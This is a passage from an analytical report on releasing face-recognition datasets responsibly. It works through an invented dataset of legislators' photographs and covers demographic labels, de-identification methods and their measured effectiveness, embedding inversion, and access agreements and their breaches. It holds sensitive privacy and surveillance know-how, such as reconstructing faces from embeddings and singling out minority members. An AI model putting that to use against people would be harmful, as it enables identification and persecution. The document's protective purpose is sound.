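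Someone can reduce the false alarms by flagging only the people with the highest scores. Wang and Kosinski tried this on 1,000 men, of whom 70 were gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay and 53 were not. A random selection of 100 would include about 7 gay men. A government that persecutes gay people might accept such an error rate, and everyone it flagged could suffer.

The classifier in the example would correctly flag about 74 of the 1,850 invented legislators and wrongly flag about 350. The dataset might make its guesses more accurate, since it has about 46 photographs of each person and five were enough to improve the results considerably in the dating study. The EU's ban on biometric categorisation covers many uses of such a classifier, but people elsewhere can still build one.

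### Singling out a group correctly

Correct ethnicity labels don't produce the false alarms that inferred ones can. Suppose 56 of the 1,850 legislators belong to a small ethnic minority. Someone hostile to that minority could filter the dataset by ethnicity, compute face embeddings for those 56 members and search photographs of demonstrations for them. Equal recognition accuracy across groups would not protect these members, because the harm comes from recognising them correctly.

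This kind of targeting already happens. Raji and colleagues cite a 2019 report in the *New York Times* on China's use of face recognition to profile the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In one city, the police system checked 500,000 times in a month whether a face was Uyghur. Fixing the errors in such a system would make it more dangerous to the people it targets.

Discrimination can also start with the person who chooses whom to scan, and even error-free software would not prevent it. In 2025, 24% of the people South Wales Police officers chose to scan with a phone app were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the area's population and 11% of arrests. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*. The percentage is somewhat uncertain because the force made only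 271 such scans that year.

The National Physical Laboratory found that the choice of search photographs can affect fairness more than bias in the software does. With no threshold and equal numbers of searches for each group, 20% of the top-ranked wrong candidates were Black women and 13% were white men. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match British arrest numbers, these shares became 4% and 47%. An audit that tests only the software can't detect this effect, however good its dataset is.

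### Privacy versus representation

Despite these risks, auditors need some demographic labels to test for bias. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, calls on all police forces to run such tests routinely. Collecting no ethnicity data would protect the people in a dataset but could leave others exposed to unmeasured errors.

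A balanced dataset also puts a heavier burden on small groups. CelebSET contains 800 images each of Black and white celebrities, taken from a collection with 29,613 images labelled Black and 338,896 labelled white. Raji and colleagues write that this made an image of a Black celebrity twice as likely to be included as an image of a white one. Their own counts imply that it was about 11 times as likely, since CelebSET includes 2.7% of the images labelled Black and 0.24% of those labelled white. These figures are for images, and the ratio for people may differ.

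Attempts to improve representation can also lead to exploitation. Raji and colleagues describe a company that agreed with Zimbabwe's government to collect images of millions of citizens' faces from security cameras and a national database. The deal could have made face recognition more accurate for Africans, but the company did not seek the citizens' consent.

The invented dataset would have the same problem if its creators published a balanced subset. Choosing 40 of the 56 minority legislators and 40 of the other 1,794 would make a minority legislator 32 times as likely to be included as another legislator. A better approach would be to keep everyone in the dataset and calculate each group's error rate separately. Everyone would then be equally likely to be included, although a label would still expose a member of a small minority more than a member of the majority.

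Many audits can use volunteers instead of public figures, as the British tests and Sony's FHIBE dataset show. Ethnicity labels for legislators are easiest to justify when an audit can't use volunteers, for example when it tests whether software that names speakers in parliamentary video makes more mistakes on minority members.

### Labels for the legislator dataset

The creators should ask of each label who needs it and what it would allow others to do.

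| Label | Legitimate use | Main risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Labelling speakers in debates | Finding a named person | Keep in a separate file |
| Identity number | Matching photographs of one person | Little by itself | Include |
| Gender | Comparing errors | Selecting women as targets | Include as declared, with an option to leave it blank |
| Age group when photographed | Separating age effects from others | Small | Include |
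| Ethnicity | Comparing errors | Singling out minorities, training classifiers | Keep separate, and only with consent |
| Party | Political research | Training classifiers of political views | Leave out |
| Religion or sexual orientation | None for testing recognition | Persecution | Never collect |

A dataset for testing face recognition doesn't need to include legislators' party affiliations, and including them would give developers a ready-made training set for guessing political views from faces. Political scientists who have a good reason to study party affiliation can add it from the parliament's website.

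Gender is also easy to find elsewhere, and it is useful in an audit. At a threshold of 0.80, the custody software made wrong matches in 3.8% of searches for women and 1.5% for men. Age groups would help auditors avoid the problem in CelebSET, where groups that differed in skin colour also differed in age.

Ethnicity needs the most care. The creators should use only the ethnicity that legislators have declared themselves, and only if those legislators agree to its use in the dataset. Labels from fan websites are a poor substitute. Raji and colleagues found such labels for 41,678 people on Microsoft's celebrity list, but only 10 were labelled "Hispanic", which looks like a fault in the labelling. Having annotators rate skin type would avoid racial categories, but it would add a label that the legislators never gave. Using software to measure the brightness and contrast of the pictures is a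 less intrusive way to check whether poor exposure causes errors.

If minority members consent at the same rate as everyone else, about 30%, the separate file will contain 17 of the 56. One person whom the software always fails to recognise would then lower the group's accuracy by about six percentage points. The file could reveal a gap as large as Clarifai's, but not one of two or three points. Detecting a gap that small would require more people, and more photographs of the same 17 wouldn't help. The creators should report this uncertainty with any result and publish the ethnic make-up of the whole dataset only as totals, where official records allow it. If only a few members of a group consent, the creators should leave out that group's labels, which would add almost nothing to an audit but would make those people easy to find.

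## Altering the faces or releasing something else

Leaving out sensitive labels doesn't stop software from recognising the people in the photographs. Creators who want to prevent that can alter the faces, which is known as de-identification, or withhold the photographs and publish something else.

### Blurring, pixelation and masks

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Pixelation divides the face into blocks and gives each block a single colour. Masking covers the face with a plain shape. All three are quick and need no training data.

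Software can often recognise a blurred face that may look anonymous to a person. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) tested 17 de-identification methods against three current recognisers in *FDeID-Toolbox*. After heavy blurring, the recogniser ArcFace matched 96.6% of the faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild and 77.4% of those in another collection, AgeDB.

A mask should work better because it leaves no face to compare, but the test results for masks are hard to interpret. ArcFace failed to match 57.1% of masked faces in the first collection and only 6.6% in the second. Several figures for the first collection are exact sevenths, which suggests the software could process very few masked faces. Even so, creators who want to protect bystanders should crop them out or cover their faces completely, because blurring protects them so little.

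### Averaging faces with k-Same

The k-Same method, which Elaine Newton, Latanya Sweeney and Bradley Malin published in 2005, has a mathematical guarantee. It sorts the faces into groups of *k* similar ones and replaces each face with its group's average.

If *k* is 10, the ten released pictures in a group are identical, so software has to give all ten the same name. Each picture replaced a different person's photograph, so that name is right for at most one of them. The software therefore identifies at most 1/10 of the people correctly, or 1/*k* in general, however good it is.

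*IdentityDP* (2021) notes that the guarantee depends on each person appearing only once and on the creators processing the whole collection together. The legislator dataset fails the first condition because it has about 46 photographs per person. The ten most similar faces could all belong to one senator, in which case their average would closely resemble her.

Requiring each group to contain ten different people doesn't fully prevent identification. Suppose the creators give every legislator a serial number and choose new people to average with each photograph. Anyone who has the original photographs can rerun the method and see who went into each average. If two averages carry the number 412 and the two groups have only one person in common, that person is number 412.

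The creators could instead put the 1,850 legislators into 185 permanent groups of ten. They would also have to make the labels identical within each group, because in a group of nine men and one woman, a gender label would identify the woman.

In the toolbox tests, the three recognisers failed to match between 52% and 71% of faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild when *k* was 5, but only 34% to 55% when *k* was 10. Larger groups protected people less, possibly because averaging many lookalikes cancels their differences and leaves what they share with the original. These results don't contradict the 1/*k* limit, because the test checked whether an altered face still matched its original, not whether software could tell the members of a group apart, and because some people in the collection have several photographs.

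Averaged faces also look blurry and doubled where the features don't line up. According to *Face De-Identification* (2026), a later version called k-Same-Net avoids this by generating the shared face with a model trained on other people, while keeping the 1/*k* limit. Another variant, k-Same-Select, replaces each face with a single real face from the group. It defeated the recognisers more than 90% of the time, but in the legislator dataset it would show one member's face in another member's photographs.

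### Replacement faces and small perturbations

Newer methods generate a replacement face. Many use a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces faces and a second classifies them as real or generated, which trains the first to produce convincing faces. One of these, CIAGAN, also steers the new face towards a different identity. Diffusion methods start from noise and remove it in steps until a face appears. Some methods, such as G²Face, are reversible, so an authorised person can recover the original face. This is a risk in a public release because someone might leak or steal the means of reversing it.

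Perturbation methods keep the face and change its pixels slightly. The software calculates how each pixel affects the similarity between the altered face and the original, then adjusts the pixels to reduce that similarity. In the toolbox tests, the software did this 20 times and could change no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels.

Developers calculate these changes using a particular recogniser, and the changes may not work on others. PGD, a standard perturbation method, protected 7.7% of faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild from ArcFace but only 0.8% from another recogniser, AdaFace. Dataset creators also can't update copies people have already downloaded, so the changes would have to work against future recognisers too.

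### Measuring privacy and usefulness together

For a second comparison in *How Private is Private?*, Wei and colleagues combined four collections of web photographs, one derived from the withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M, into a pool of about 70 million images. They removed duplicates and badly blurred pictures, used software to sharpen small ones, and sampled similar numbers of people from 14 combinations of gender and ethnicity. In the resulting benchmark, UTILFACE, the largest ethnic group is 2.3 times the size of the smallest, compared with 53 times before sampling.

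They scored 12 methods with a measure called HiFD, which combines five scores from 0 to 1:

- *P*, privacy, is how different the original and altered faces look to three recognisers.
- *Q*, quality, is how close the altered picture is to the original and how free it is of visible faults.
- *U*₁ covers age, gender, ethnicity, expression and the positions of facial features.
- *U*₂ covers the direction of gaze and very brief expressions.
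- *U*₃ covers the pulse, which software can estimate from tiny changes of skin colour in video.

The three *U* scores come from running the same software on the original and the altered face and comparing the results. If the software estimates an age of 50 for the original and 60 for the altered face, the age score is 1 − 10/100 = 0.9. This approach needs no labels, but dividing the age difference by 100 years makes the score lenient.

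HiFD is the harmonic mean of the five scores:

HiFD = 5 / (1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/*U*₁ + 1/*U*₂ + 1/*U*₃)

A harmonic mean is low whenever any of the scores in it is close to zero. Adv-Makeup, which adds digital make-up around the eyes, scored 0.012 for privacy, 0.524 for quality, and 0.960, 0.941 and 0.931 on three measures of usefulness. Its ordinary average is 0.673, the highest of the 12 methods, even though it hides almost nothing. Its harmonic mean is 5 / (83.3 + 1.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.1), or about 0.06, the lowest of the 12.

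The table shows each method's HiFD score, the share of faces that the recognisers could no longer match with their originals, and the share of picture pairs that volunteers thought showed the same person. At the threshold used, the recognisers wrongly matched one in 1,000 pairs of pictures of different people.

| Method | How it alters the face | HiFD | Software no longer matched | People saw the same person |
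|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | Perturbation | 0.607 | 93.0% | 91% |
| TI-DIM | Perturbation | 0.509 | 93.5% | 89% |
| Chameleon | Perturbation | 0.508 | 27.0% | 93% |
| G²Face | Generated face | 0.400 | 1.0% | 61% |
| DiffAM | Generated make-up | 0.394 | 0.4% | 64% |
| CIAGAN | Generated face | 0.369 | 95.9% | 11% |
| MI-FGSM | Perturbation | 0.343 | 8.0% | 98% |
| WeakenDiff | Generated face | 0.332 | 0.1% | 80% |
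| PGD | Perturbation | 0.321 | 7.9% | 100% |
| AMT-GAN | Generated make-up | 0.282 | 0.2% | 73% |
| DeID-rPPG | Generated face that keeps the pulse | 0.061 | 0.0% | 98% |
| Adv-Makeup | Generated make-up | 0.056 | 0.0% | 98% |

Only three methods stopped the software from matching most faces. Two of them, TIP-IM and TI-DIM, did little to stop people from matching the faces. Volunteers who compared each altered face with its original judged that about nine in ten pairs showed the same person. The changes were also easy to see. On a five-point scale of how closely a picture resembled a real photograph, TIP-IM averaged 1.55 and unaltered pictures 3.32. CIAGAN hid people from human viewers, but volunteers judged that only 16% of the traits they checked, such as age and expression, still matched the original. The study had only 22 volunteers and 30 original faces, so small differences between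 methods mean little.

Creators should look at the matching rate before the HiFD score. Chameleon ranks third although software still matched 73% of its faces, while CIAGAN ranks sixth because it loses so much other information. The scale of the privacy score also makes all the results look worse than they are, because a score of 0.5 already means the altered face is about as unlike the original as a stranger's. A method that achieved this and preserved everything else perfectly would have a HiFD score of only about 0.83. Pulse doesn't matter for still photographs, and without the scores that need video, TIP-IM's result would be 0.61, still the highest.

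A bigger concern is that the two comparisons gave conflicting results. In the toolbox tests, TIP-IM protected only 5% to 23% of faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild, depending on the recogniser. The comparisons used different photographs and thresholds, and may have used different perturbation strengths. Anyone planning to use such a method should test it on their own photographs with several recognisers.

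### What identifies a public figure besides the face

Data protection law no longer applies to photographs once they are anonymous, meaning that nobody can identify the people in them by any means reasonably likely to be used. Public figures are hard to anonymise, even with a perfect replacement face, because a caption or file name may include their name and the rest of the picture may contain enough clues to identify them.

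In *Contrastive Privacy*, Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026) developed a test for such clues and tried it on 30 photographs of the actor Leonardo DiCaprio. They had AI models black out whatever might identify the celebrities, then compared each redacted photograph with the unredacted and redacted versions of another photograph. If the first photograph is more similar to the unredacted version, it probably still contains something connected with what the redaction removed.

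Similarity here means how close two photographs are in content, which a general image model measures. For example, if a redacted photograph is at distance 0.30 from the redacted version of a second photograph and 0.25 from the unredacted version, the difference is 0.05. The collection's score is the largest such difference across all pairs, and 0 is the best possible score.

The test found several kinds of clue. One model left a poster for a film starring DiCaprio, along with his co-star Margot Robbie. Another left an ocean map that pointed to a conference associated with DiCaprio and the politician John Kerry. The test can also miss obvious clues. One redacted collection scored a perfect 0 even though a sign behind the blacked-out faces spelled out DiCaprio's name. Bissias and colleagues repeated the test with two other image models, and none of 94 redacted collections scored 0 with all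 three.

Asking a chatbot whether a picture is anonymous is even less reliable. Bissias and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a redacted photograph of DiCaprio and Kerry and asked whether anything in it could identify DiCaprio. The answer was yes, and it mentioned a red bracelet and the likely location. When they asked whether he could be identified conclusively, the answer was no. When they asked who the two people were, the model misidentified them as the politician Nigel Farage and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson.

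Someone who knows a person well may recognise clues that a stranger would miss. In another experiment, Bissias and colleagues generated 100 pictures of an imaginary child and hid the head and skin. An ordinary image model found no link between the pictures. After they trained the model on the child's pictures, its score for linking them rose to 0.148, and it fell back to 0 when they hid the clothing too. A politician's staff and constituents have seen her many times, so they are more like the trained model.

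The most direct clue to a public figure's identity is the original photograph, which is usually still online. If a legislator's face is replaced but her suit and the lectern are unchanged, a reverse image search may find the original and a caption that names her. Tight cropping removes much of this evidence but leaves hair and lighting. HiFD doesn't measure this risk because its privacy score compares only faces. Creators should therefore describe altered photographs of public figures as de-identified, not anonymous.

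### Which research survives altered faces

In 2021 Kaiyu Yang and colleagues blurred the faces in ImageNet, a collection of images for training software to recognise objects. About 17% of the images contained at least one face. Models trained and tested on the blurred version were at most about one percentage point less accurate, and they transferred equally well to several other tasks. Accuracy fell more for objects that often appear close to a face, such as harmonicas. The experiment was an early sign that object recognition rarely needs identifiable faces.

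Altering faces does more harm to tasks that depend on the face itself. The table shows the accuracy of standard software in the toolbox tests. The software chose one of seven ethnicity categories and one of seven expressions, so random guesses at each would be right about 14% of the time if all categories were equally common.

| Alteration | Gender | Ethnicity | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 72.0% | 70.5% |
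| Heavy blur | 93.6% | 69.3% | 24.6% |
| Black mask | 65.4% | 20.3% | 14.6% |
| k-Same, *k* = 10 | 71.9% | 27.5% | 20.3% |
| CIAGAN | 56.6% | 19.9% | 29.0% |
| TIP-IM | 88.6% | 61.6% | 68.9% |

Heavy blur is a poor choice for research on expressions because it removes most of the expression and leaves ethnicity and identity largely readable. TIP-IM keeps expression almost intact but protects people only from some face recognition software. Keeping ethnicity readable, which HiFD counts in a method's favor, isn't always an advantage, because someone could use the faces to train a classifier that guesses ethnicity.

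Some research on politicians can be done without faces. Qi and Ling (2026), in *Perceive, Refine, Reason*, studied 103,920 Facebook images from 472 members of the US Congress. They used software to find nine kinds of object, including flags, ties and podiums, and measured the size and position of each flag. More conservative members displayed larger US flags. The researchers could have taken the same measurements with every face covered, but they needed the members' names to link the pictures with ideology scores. Covering the faces in a dataset like this would make it less useful for training a face recognition system, but it wouldn't hide who posted the pictures.

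A face recognition audit can't use altered faces, because it depends on the information that de-identification removes. If the alteration works, the recogniser fails on everyone and the audit finds no meaningful difference between groups. Any altered face that the recogniser can still match to a person still identifies that person. An auditor could give each legislator a consistent generated face, but the results would then depend on how well the generator produces faces from each group.

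Audits of gender classifiers have a similar problem. Averaging faces in groups of ten with the k-Same method reduced accuracy from 94.4% to 71.9%. A three-point difference in accuracy between demographic groups could easily come from the averaging rather than the classifier.

### Links, keys and embeddings

Dataset creators can publish links to photographs instead of the files themselves. *So-Fake* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for part of a dataset for detecting fake images. It releases files from Reddit, Bluesky and Tumblr where the platforms' policies allow it, but only links for images from X and Instagram.

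Links let people keep some control, because anyone who deletes a picture from its original page also removes it from future downloads. However, links don't hide anyone from a user who downloads the pictures while they are still available. The dataset also shrinks as links stop working, which its creators can't control. If 5% of the links in the legislator dataset stopped working each year, about 77% of the photographs would remain after five years, but only about 60% of the same-person pairs, since a pair needs both photographs. Researchers who downloaded the pictures in different years would be testing on different sets of photographs.

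Creators can publish a cryptographic hash of each image file, a short code that changes if the file changes, so that users can check whether their copy is identical. This wouldn't recover missing images.

UTILFACE consists of identity keys, file names and scripts that process the source photographs. Wei and colleagues release no photographs or embeddings and offer to remove people on request. This adds little exposure, but researchers can rebuild the benchmark only if they can still get the source collections. The method wouldn't suit the legislator dataset unless a parliament's archive already held the photographs under stable file names.

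Embeddings are a poor substitute for photographs because software can turn them back into faces. In 2018 Guangcan Mai and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct faces from the embeddings of a widely used recogniser. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the recogniser matched the reconstructions to the original photograph 95.2% of the time and to a different photograph of the same person 58.1% of the time, at a threshold where it wrongly matched one pair of strangers in 1,000.

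Removing the names from the embeddings would give the legislators little protection, because anyone could run the same recogniser on their official portraits and see which embeddings match. Even if the recogniser were secret, someone might be able to align its embeddings with those from another model. Embeddings also allow little research, because they record how one recogniser represents each face and can't be used to test a new one.

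### Annotations, totals and testing on a server

For many projects, creators can publish their measurements instead of the pictures. For a study like Qi and Ling's, they could release a table with the size and position of the flags in each image. Other researchers could then repeat the statistical analysis or try a different measure of ideology. They couldn't check whether the software had mistaken a red tie for a flag, so the creators should also report its error rates on a hand-checked sample.

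Totals reveal less about individuals than a table with one row per picture, but totals for small groups can still expose a person's results. Suppose the creators report that a recogniser failed on 210 photographs of a minority group, and one member then withdraws. If the new total is 160, anyone who knows who withdrew can work out that the recogniser failed on 50 of that person's photographs. The creators can reduce this risk by updating the totals only after several people have joined or left.

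A dataset's creators can test new recognisers without giving out photographs by running the software themselves. NIST does this in its official tests, where developers submit their software and never see most of the images. The holder of the legislator dataset could put the photographs on a computer with no internet connection, run each recogniser there and return only agreed scores. This prevents companies from training on the test photographs, a problem Raji and colleagues pointed out for CelebSET.

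Server testing has drawbacks too. The holder has to pay for computers and staff for as long as the test runs. It also has to limit how often developers submit software and how detailed the results are, because a developer could otherwise learn about particular photographs by trial and error. Outside researchers can't look for wrong labels themselves, although the holder could invite someone to inspect a sample. Many commercial services run only on the company's own computers, so the holder has to send the company the photographs to audit them. The main protection is then a contract that forbids the company from keeping the photographs.

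### The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark

The Gender Shades audit used a set of official portraits called the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. The Algorithmic Justice League stopped providing the portraits because, it says, the GDPR now protects many of them. For the fifth anniversary of the 2018 study, the League announced a replacement called GS5-API-Results, which contains the original responses from the three companies' software. It invited readers to sign up to hear when the dataset is available.

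The legal reason is understandable but doesn't clearly cover the whole benchmark, since three of the parliaments are African and the league is American. The league could perhaps have kept the African portraits available, and the South African ones alone had been enough to show a large gap. But then a project about unequal treatment would have left only African politicians' faces in circulation.

The stored responses let researchers check the published error rates or calculate other statistics, provided the file links each response to the person's gender and skin type. If the file also includes the confidence scores that some services return, researchers could check whether those scores were lower for some groups.

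The responses can't show how any newer product performs. Without the portraits, nobody can check the skin-type labels or whether lighting or pose explains a particular error. But the portraits alone couldn't reproduce the original study, because IBM no longer makes face analysis software and Microsoft has announced the retirement of its gender classifier. The stored responses are evidence that nobody could collect again. Auditors should therefore save the full responses when they run a test, even if they also plan to release the photographs.

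### Options for the legislator dataset

The table compares the options for the 86,000 photographs of 1,850 legislators.

| Release | What it hides | Research it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred faces | Little from software | Objects, clothing and setting |
| Masked faces | The face, but not the setting | Objects, clothing and setting |
| k-Same averages | Who is who within a group, if the groups are permanent | Very little research on faces |
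| Generated faces | With the strongest method, the face from software and most viewers | Objects and setting, some detection of faces |
| Perturbed faces | The face from some software, but not from people | Expression, gaze and age |
| Links | Nothing while the links work | Everything, on a shrinking set |
| Embeddings | Little, even without names | Comparisons with one recogniser |
| Measurements and totals | The photographs, and individuals if groups are large | Repeating and extending the statistics |
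| Testing on a server | The photographs from everyone except the holder | Tests of any recogniser that developers submit |

Altering the faces would defeat the legislator dataset's main purpose, which is to test face recognition. The creators should leave the legislators' faces unaltered and cover or crop out any remaining bystanders. They can openly publish the photographs of the 555 legislators who agreed, as far as their consent allows. Those photographs alone form more than 570,000 same-person pairs, which is plenty for a public test of face verification.

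For the other 1,295 legislators, testing on a server exposes the photographs least and would add about 1.3 million pairs. The holder would still have the legal duties, because it computes the embeddings itself. The Berlin institute would still need an exception for biometric data, and the Chicago company couldn't run the test without written releases. The institute could publish the scores from each test as totals. Researchers studying why a recogniser fails would still need to see the photographs it failed on.

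## Restricting access to stated purposes

Restricted access suits photographs that dataset creators don't want to publish openly but can't alter without ruining the research. Applicants state what they will use the data for, and the creators hold them to it. This depends on checks before and after the creators share the data, but some widely used agreements provide for very few checks afterwards.

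### From application to expiry

An application usually starts with a form or an email. The dataset's creators should ask who will use the photographs, what experiment they plan, which labels they need and where they will store the files. "Face recognition research" is too vague to be a stated purpose. "Measuring whether a named recogniser misses more women than men in badly lit pictures" is much better because someone can later compare it with what the applicant publishes.

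The creators then check the applicant and the institution. An email from a university address proves only that the applicant has an account there, so the creators should also look up the applicant's earlier work or call the department.

Next, someone reviews the stated purpose. UK Biobank (2026), a charity that gives researchers health data on 500,000 volunteers, has its epidemiologists review each proposal and publishes a summary of every approved project. It follows the Five Safes framework, which covers the data, the projects, the people, the settings in which they work and the outputs they publish. A small team can't copy all of this, but it can ask a colleague outside the project to review applications, since the dataset's creators aren't neutral when they gain citations by approving them.

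After approval, the institution signs an agreement and the creators deliver the data. The creators should use different serial numbers for the people in each recipient's copy so that they can trace a leaked copy to its recipient.

The agreement should also have an end date. UK Biobank's standard agreement lasts three years, after which researchers must delete any data they downloaded. They also have to submit an annual report, which UK Biobank checks against the original application.

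### Four levels of control

| | What the applicant does | What the creators check | What they can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through form | Ticks a box | Nothing | Very little |
| Manual approval | Writes to the creators | The person and the purpose | Contact the person, refuse renewal |
| Institutional signature | Has an authorised official sign | Also the official's authority | Hold the institution responsible |
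| Secure environment | Works on the holder's computers | Also the files taken out | End access immediately |

A click-through form relies on users' honesty. JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women's facial expressions, used an honour code for more than 20 years. Its co-creator Michael Lyons writes in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* that there was no serious abuse until two art exhibitions showed the pictures in 2019 and 2020. Access now requires vetting. JAFFE is small and its subjects weren't famous, so its years without serious abuse may not predict how people would use a dataset of senators' images.

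Manual approval can require very little. The Federal University of Paraná (UFPR) in Brazil asks applicants for 3DFE, its facial expression dataset, to send an email with a set text from a university account. For another dataset, which has photographs of 1,122 volunteers' eyes, UFPR requires a licence signed by someone who can make legal commitments for the applicant's institution, and refuses licences signed by students or faculty members. This signature helps because the institution remains responsible after students leave. But an official who signs dozens of such forms may not know what the laboratory is doing with the photographs.

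In a secure environment, researchers log in to the holder's computers, work with the data there and take out only approved results. They can see the photographs, unlike developers who submit software for testing on a server. The holder can end a researcher's access in minutes, whereas someone with a downloaded copy can ignore a request to stop using it.

### The terms for Brazilian politicians' faces

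Diano and colleagues share UFPR-PEs, their benchmark of Brazilian politicians, for academic purposes only. Their university's ethics committee for human and social sciences approved the project. They say they were authorised to collect, handle and analyse the public data, but don't have the right to display the full dataset publicly. The people whose faces appear in the paper gave written informed consent to publication.

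Asking for consent before printing a face is good practice, and many papers on public figures skip it. The paper also shows that consent can be obtained, at least from a few politicians. Approved applicants receive the faces of the rest of the 5,103 people in the videos, and the paper doesn't report consent from them.

Ethics approval doesn't ensure that data is used only for the stated purposes. A committee decides whether a project may go ahead but usually doesn't supervise the laboratories that later receive the data. Researchers may also depart from what their committee approved. One creator of DukeMTMC, a surveillance video dataset from Duke University, apologised in 2019 for violating the ethics board's guidelines. The restriction to "academic purposes" is also open to interpretation, since a university laboratory may be working for a company that sells face recognition to the police.

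### Agreements clause by clause

The University of Notre Dame in Indiana has published its license agreement for ND-sunglasses, a dataset of 15,088 photographs of 1,262 people. The dataset also includes a copy of each photograph with sunglasses added by software. Licensees may use the dataset only for internal research, and may not use it directly or indirectly to make, promote or sell products. For another dataset, ND_MFAD, the University of Notre Dame (2024) grants access only to face recognition researchers and considers requests case by case.

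"Non-commercial" is a weak restriction by itself. The JAFFE exhibition in Milan charged for entry and sold a catalogue, yet the Prada foundation, which hosted it, maintained that the exhibition was non-commercial scientific research. The term also doesn't exclude police forces or intelligence agencies, which aren't businesses. Dataset creators would do better to list the permitted uses.

Notre Dame's ban on redistribution extends even to other departments of the same institution. The terms of the RECOD lab's *RECOD Mobile Presentation-Attack Dataset (RECOD-MPAD)* (2020), a Brazilian dataset for detecting attempts to fool phone face locks, are stricter. Each licence covers one user, who may not put the files on any multi-user system. Most university laboratories run their experiments on shared servers, so many researchers would have to break this rule to use the data, which encourages them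 to ignore the agreement.

A ban on sharing "the dataset" may not clearly cover embeddings, although software can turn them back into faces. *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (Becerra, Cobos and Daza, 2026) describes better wording for a dataset that shows the unblurred faces of 65 students, all of whom consented. Recipients may not pass on the original recordings, extracted features, encrypted copies or any derived data that could compromise confidentiality. Commercial research is allowed, which seems reasonable because the threat depends more on whether recipients follow these rules than on whether they are companies or universities.

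Access terms need to address modification separately. Notre Dame forbids recipients from modifying the data without approval. Read literally, this would stop a researcher from cropping a face. The RECOD lab lets recipients modify the data as long as they don't share the result.

Becerra and colleagues also forbid recipients to re-identify the students. That ban makes little sense for public figures, whose names may be in the files and whose faces are well known. Creators need to prevent recipients from using a legislator's photographs to find her in other pictures, so the clause should ban using the dataset to identify people in images outside it.

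The Notre Dame and RECOD agreements do not explicitly ban guessing protected traits from faces. Neither does the University of Nigeria's *Biometrics, Visions and Computing (BVC-UNN) Face Dataset Agreement*, although it forbids using face images in ways that could embarrass the subject or cause them mental anguish. A good clause should allow audits that use ethnicity labels but forbid training software to guess a person's ethnicity.

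Trained models are the largest gap in access agreements. Notre Dame's agreement doesn't mention them, so it is unclear whether a recipient may publish a recogniser trained on the photographs. Becerra and colleagues require that released models not reveal who the participants are, but it may be hard to show that a model meets this condition. UK Biobank sees a reasonable prospect that someone could prompt a trained model to reproduce its training data. Dataset creators can forbid training, allow it but forbid releasing the model, or require anyone who releases a model to attach the same conditions. Forbidding training is the simplest choice for a test set.

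Notre Dame allows up to ten images in publications without further permission. The University of Nigeria also lists the people whose faces may appear in print, which protects individuals better than limiting the number of images.

The Notre Dame and RECOD agreements don't require recipients to delete a person's pictures on request or to delete the dataset by a certain date. If someone in a dataset objects, its creators can ask recipients to delete the pictures but may have no contractual right to require it. Becerra and colleagues say they will review withdrawal requests while keeping the dataset coherent, a weaker promise than Sony's for FHIBE.

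Notre Dame can respond to a breach by revoking permission and refusing access to its other datasets. This may be a more credible threat than a lawsuit to a laboratory that depends on those datasets. The people pictured aren't parties to the agreement, so they may not be able to enforce it unless it expressly gives them that right.

### Whether recipients follow the terms

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found 21 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered models trained on the face dataset MS-Celeb-1M. Microsoft's licence for the dataset allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited distribution of the dataset or its derivatives. Only three of the repositories kept the non-commercial condition, and the other 18 had licences that permit commercial use.

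They also read 14 online discussions about whether companies may use models trained on non-commercial data. One participant wrote that nearly everyone assumes data licences don't apply to trained models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Representatives of two major software libraries suggested that such use was generally fine but couldn't give an official answer.

Peng and colleagues call this evidence tentative. A permissive licence on a repository doesn't prove that any company used the model, and they didn't survey the people who had published the models. Microsoft had also offered MS-Celeb-1M as a public download, so the result is better evidence about licences without vetting than about restricted access. It does show that a dataset's conditions can disappear when someone trains a model on it, which is a good reason for those conditions to mention models explicitly.

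Signed forms don't guarantee compliance either. Applicants for CK and FERET, two older face datasets, must sign a form before they receive any images. The Milan exhibition still showed pictures from both, in breach of the terms.

### The UK Biobank breach

The most detailed recent evidence on vetted access concerns health records. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered consulting or public statistics, but three appeared to offer data on individual participants.

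All three led back to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the hospitals said that somebody who wasn't registered on the project, a postgraduate researcher in one case and a temporary employee in the other, had used a registered colleague's login. Vetting the registered researchers couldn't have stopped this, because the people who took the data had never applied.

The UK Biobank data came from a secure environment. The charity had blocked downloads of its original files in 2024, but researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those results contained participants' records. The charity believes the people involved modified the data so they could export it. A face dataset held in a secure environment has the same weakness, because a table of embeddings for 1,295 legislators is a small file that looks like ordinary research output.

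Staff partly traced the leaks by matching the records on offer with the copies given to particular projects. For one listing, a screenshot of serial numbers was enough, though serial numbers can identify a copy without showing who leaked it. But when staff obtained a dataset connected with that listing, it turned out to belong to a different hospital's project, and by June they still couldn't explain the screenshot.

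Older downloads were a larger problem than the three listings. About 700 institutions hadn't confirmed that they deleted the data after their agreements ended. Researchers had also accidentally posted participants' records on GitHub while publishing their analysis code, which journals often require.

The charity believes that nobody bought the data in the three listings, and it knows of no participant who has been identified without their own help. The records had no names, but leaving names out of a face dataset doesn't give the same protection, because the face itself identifies the person. The charity's review may also have been incomplete. It relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts, and medConfidential's *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again* calls it neither comprehensive nor forensic.

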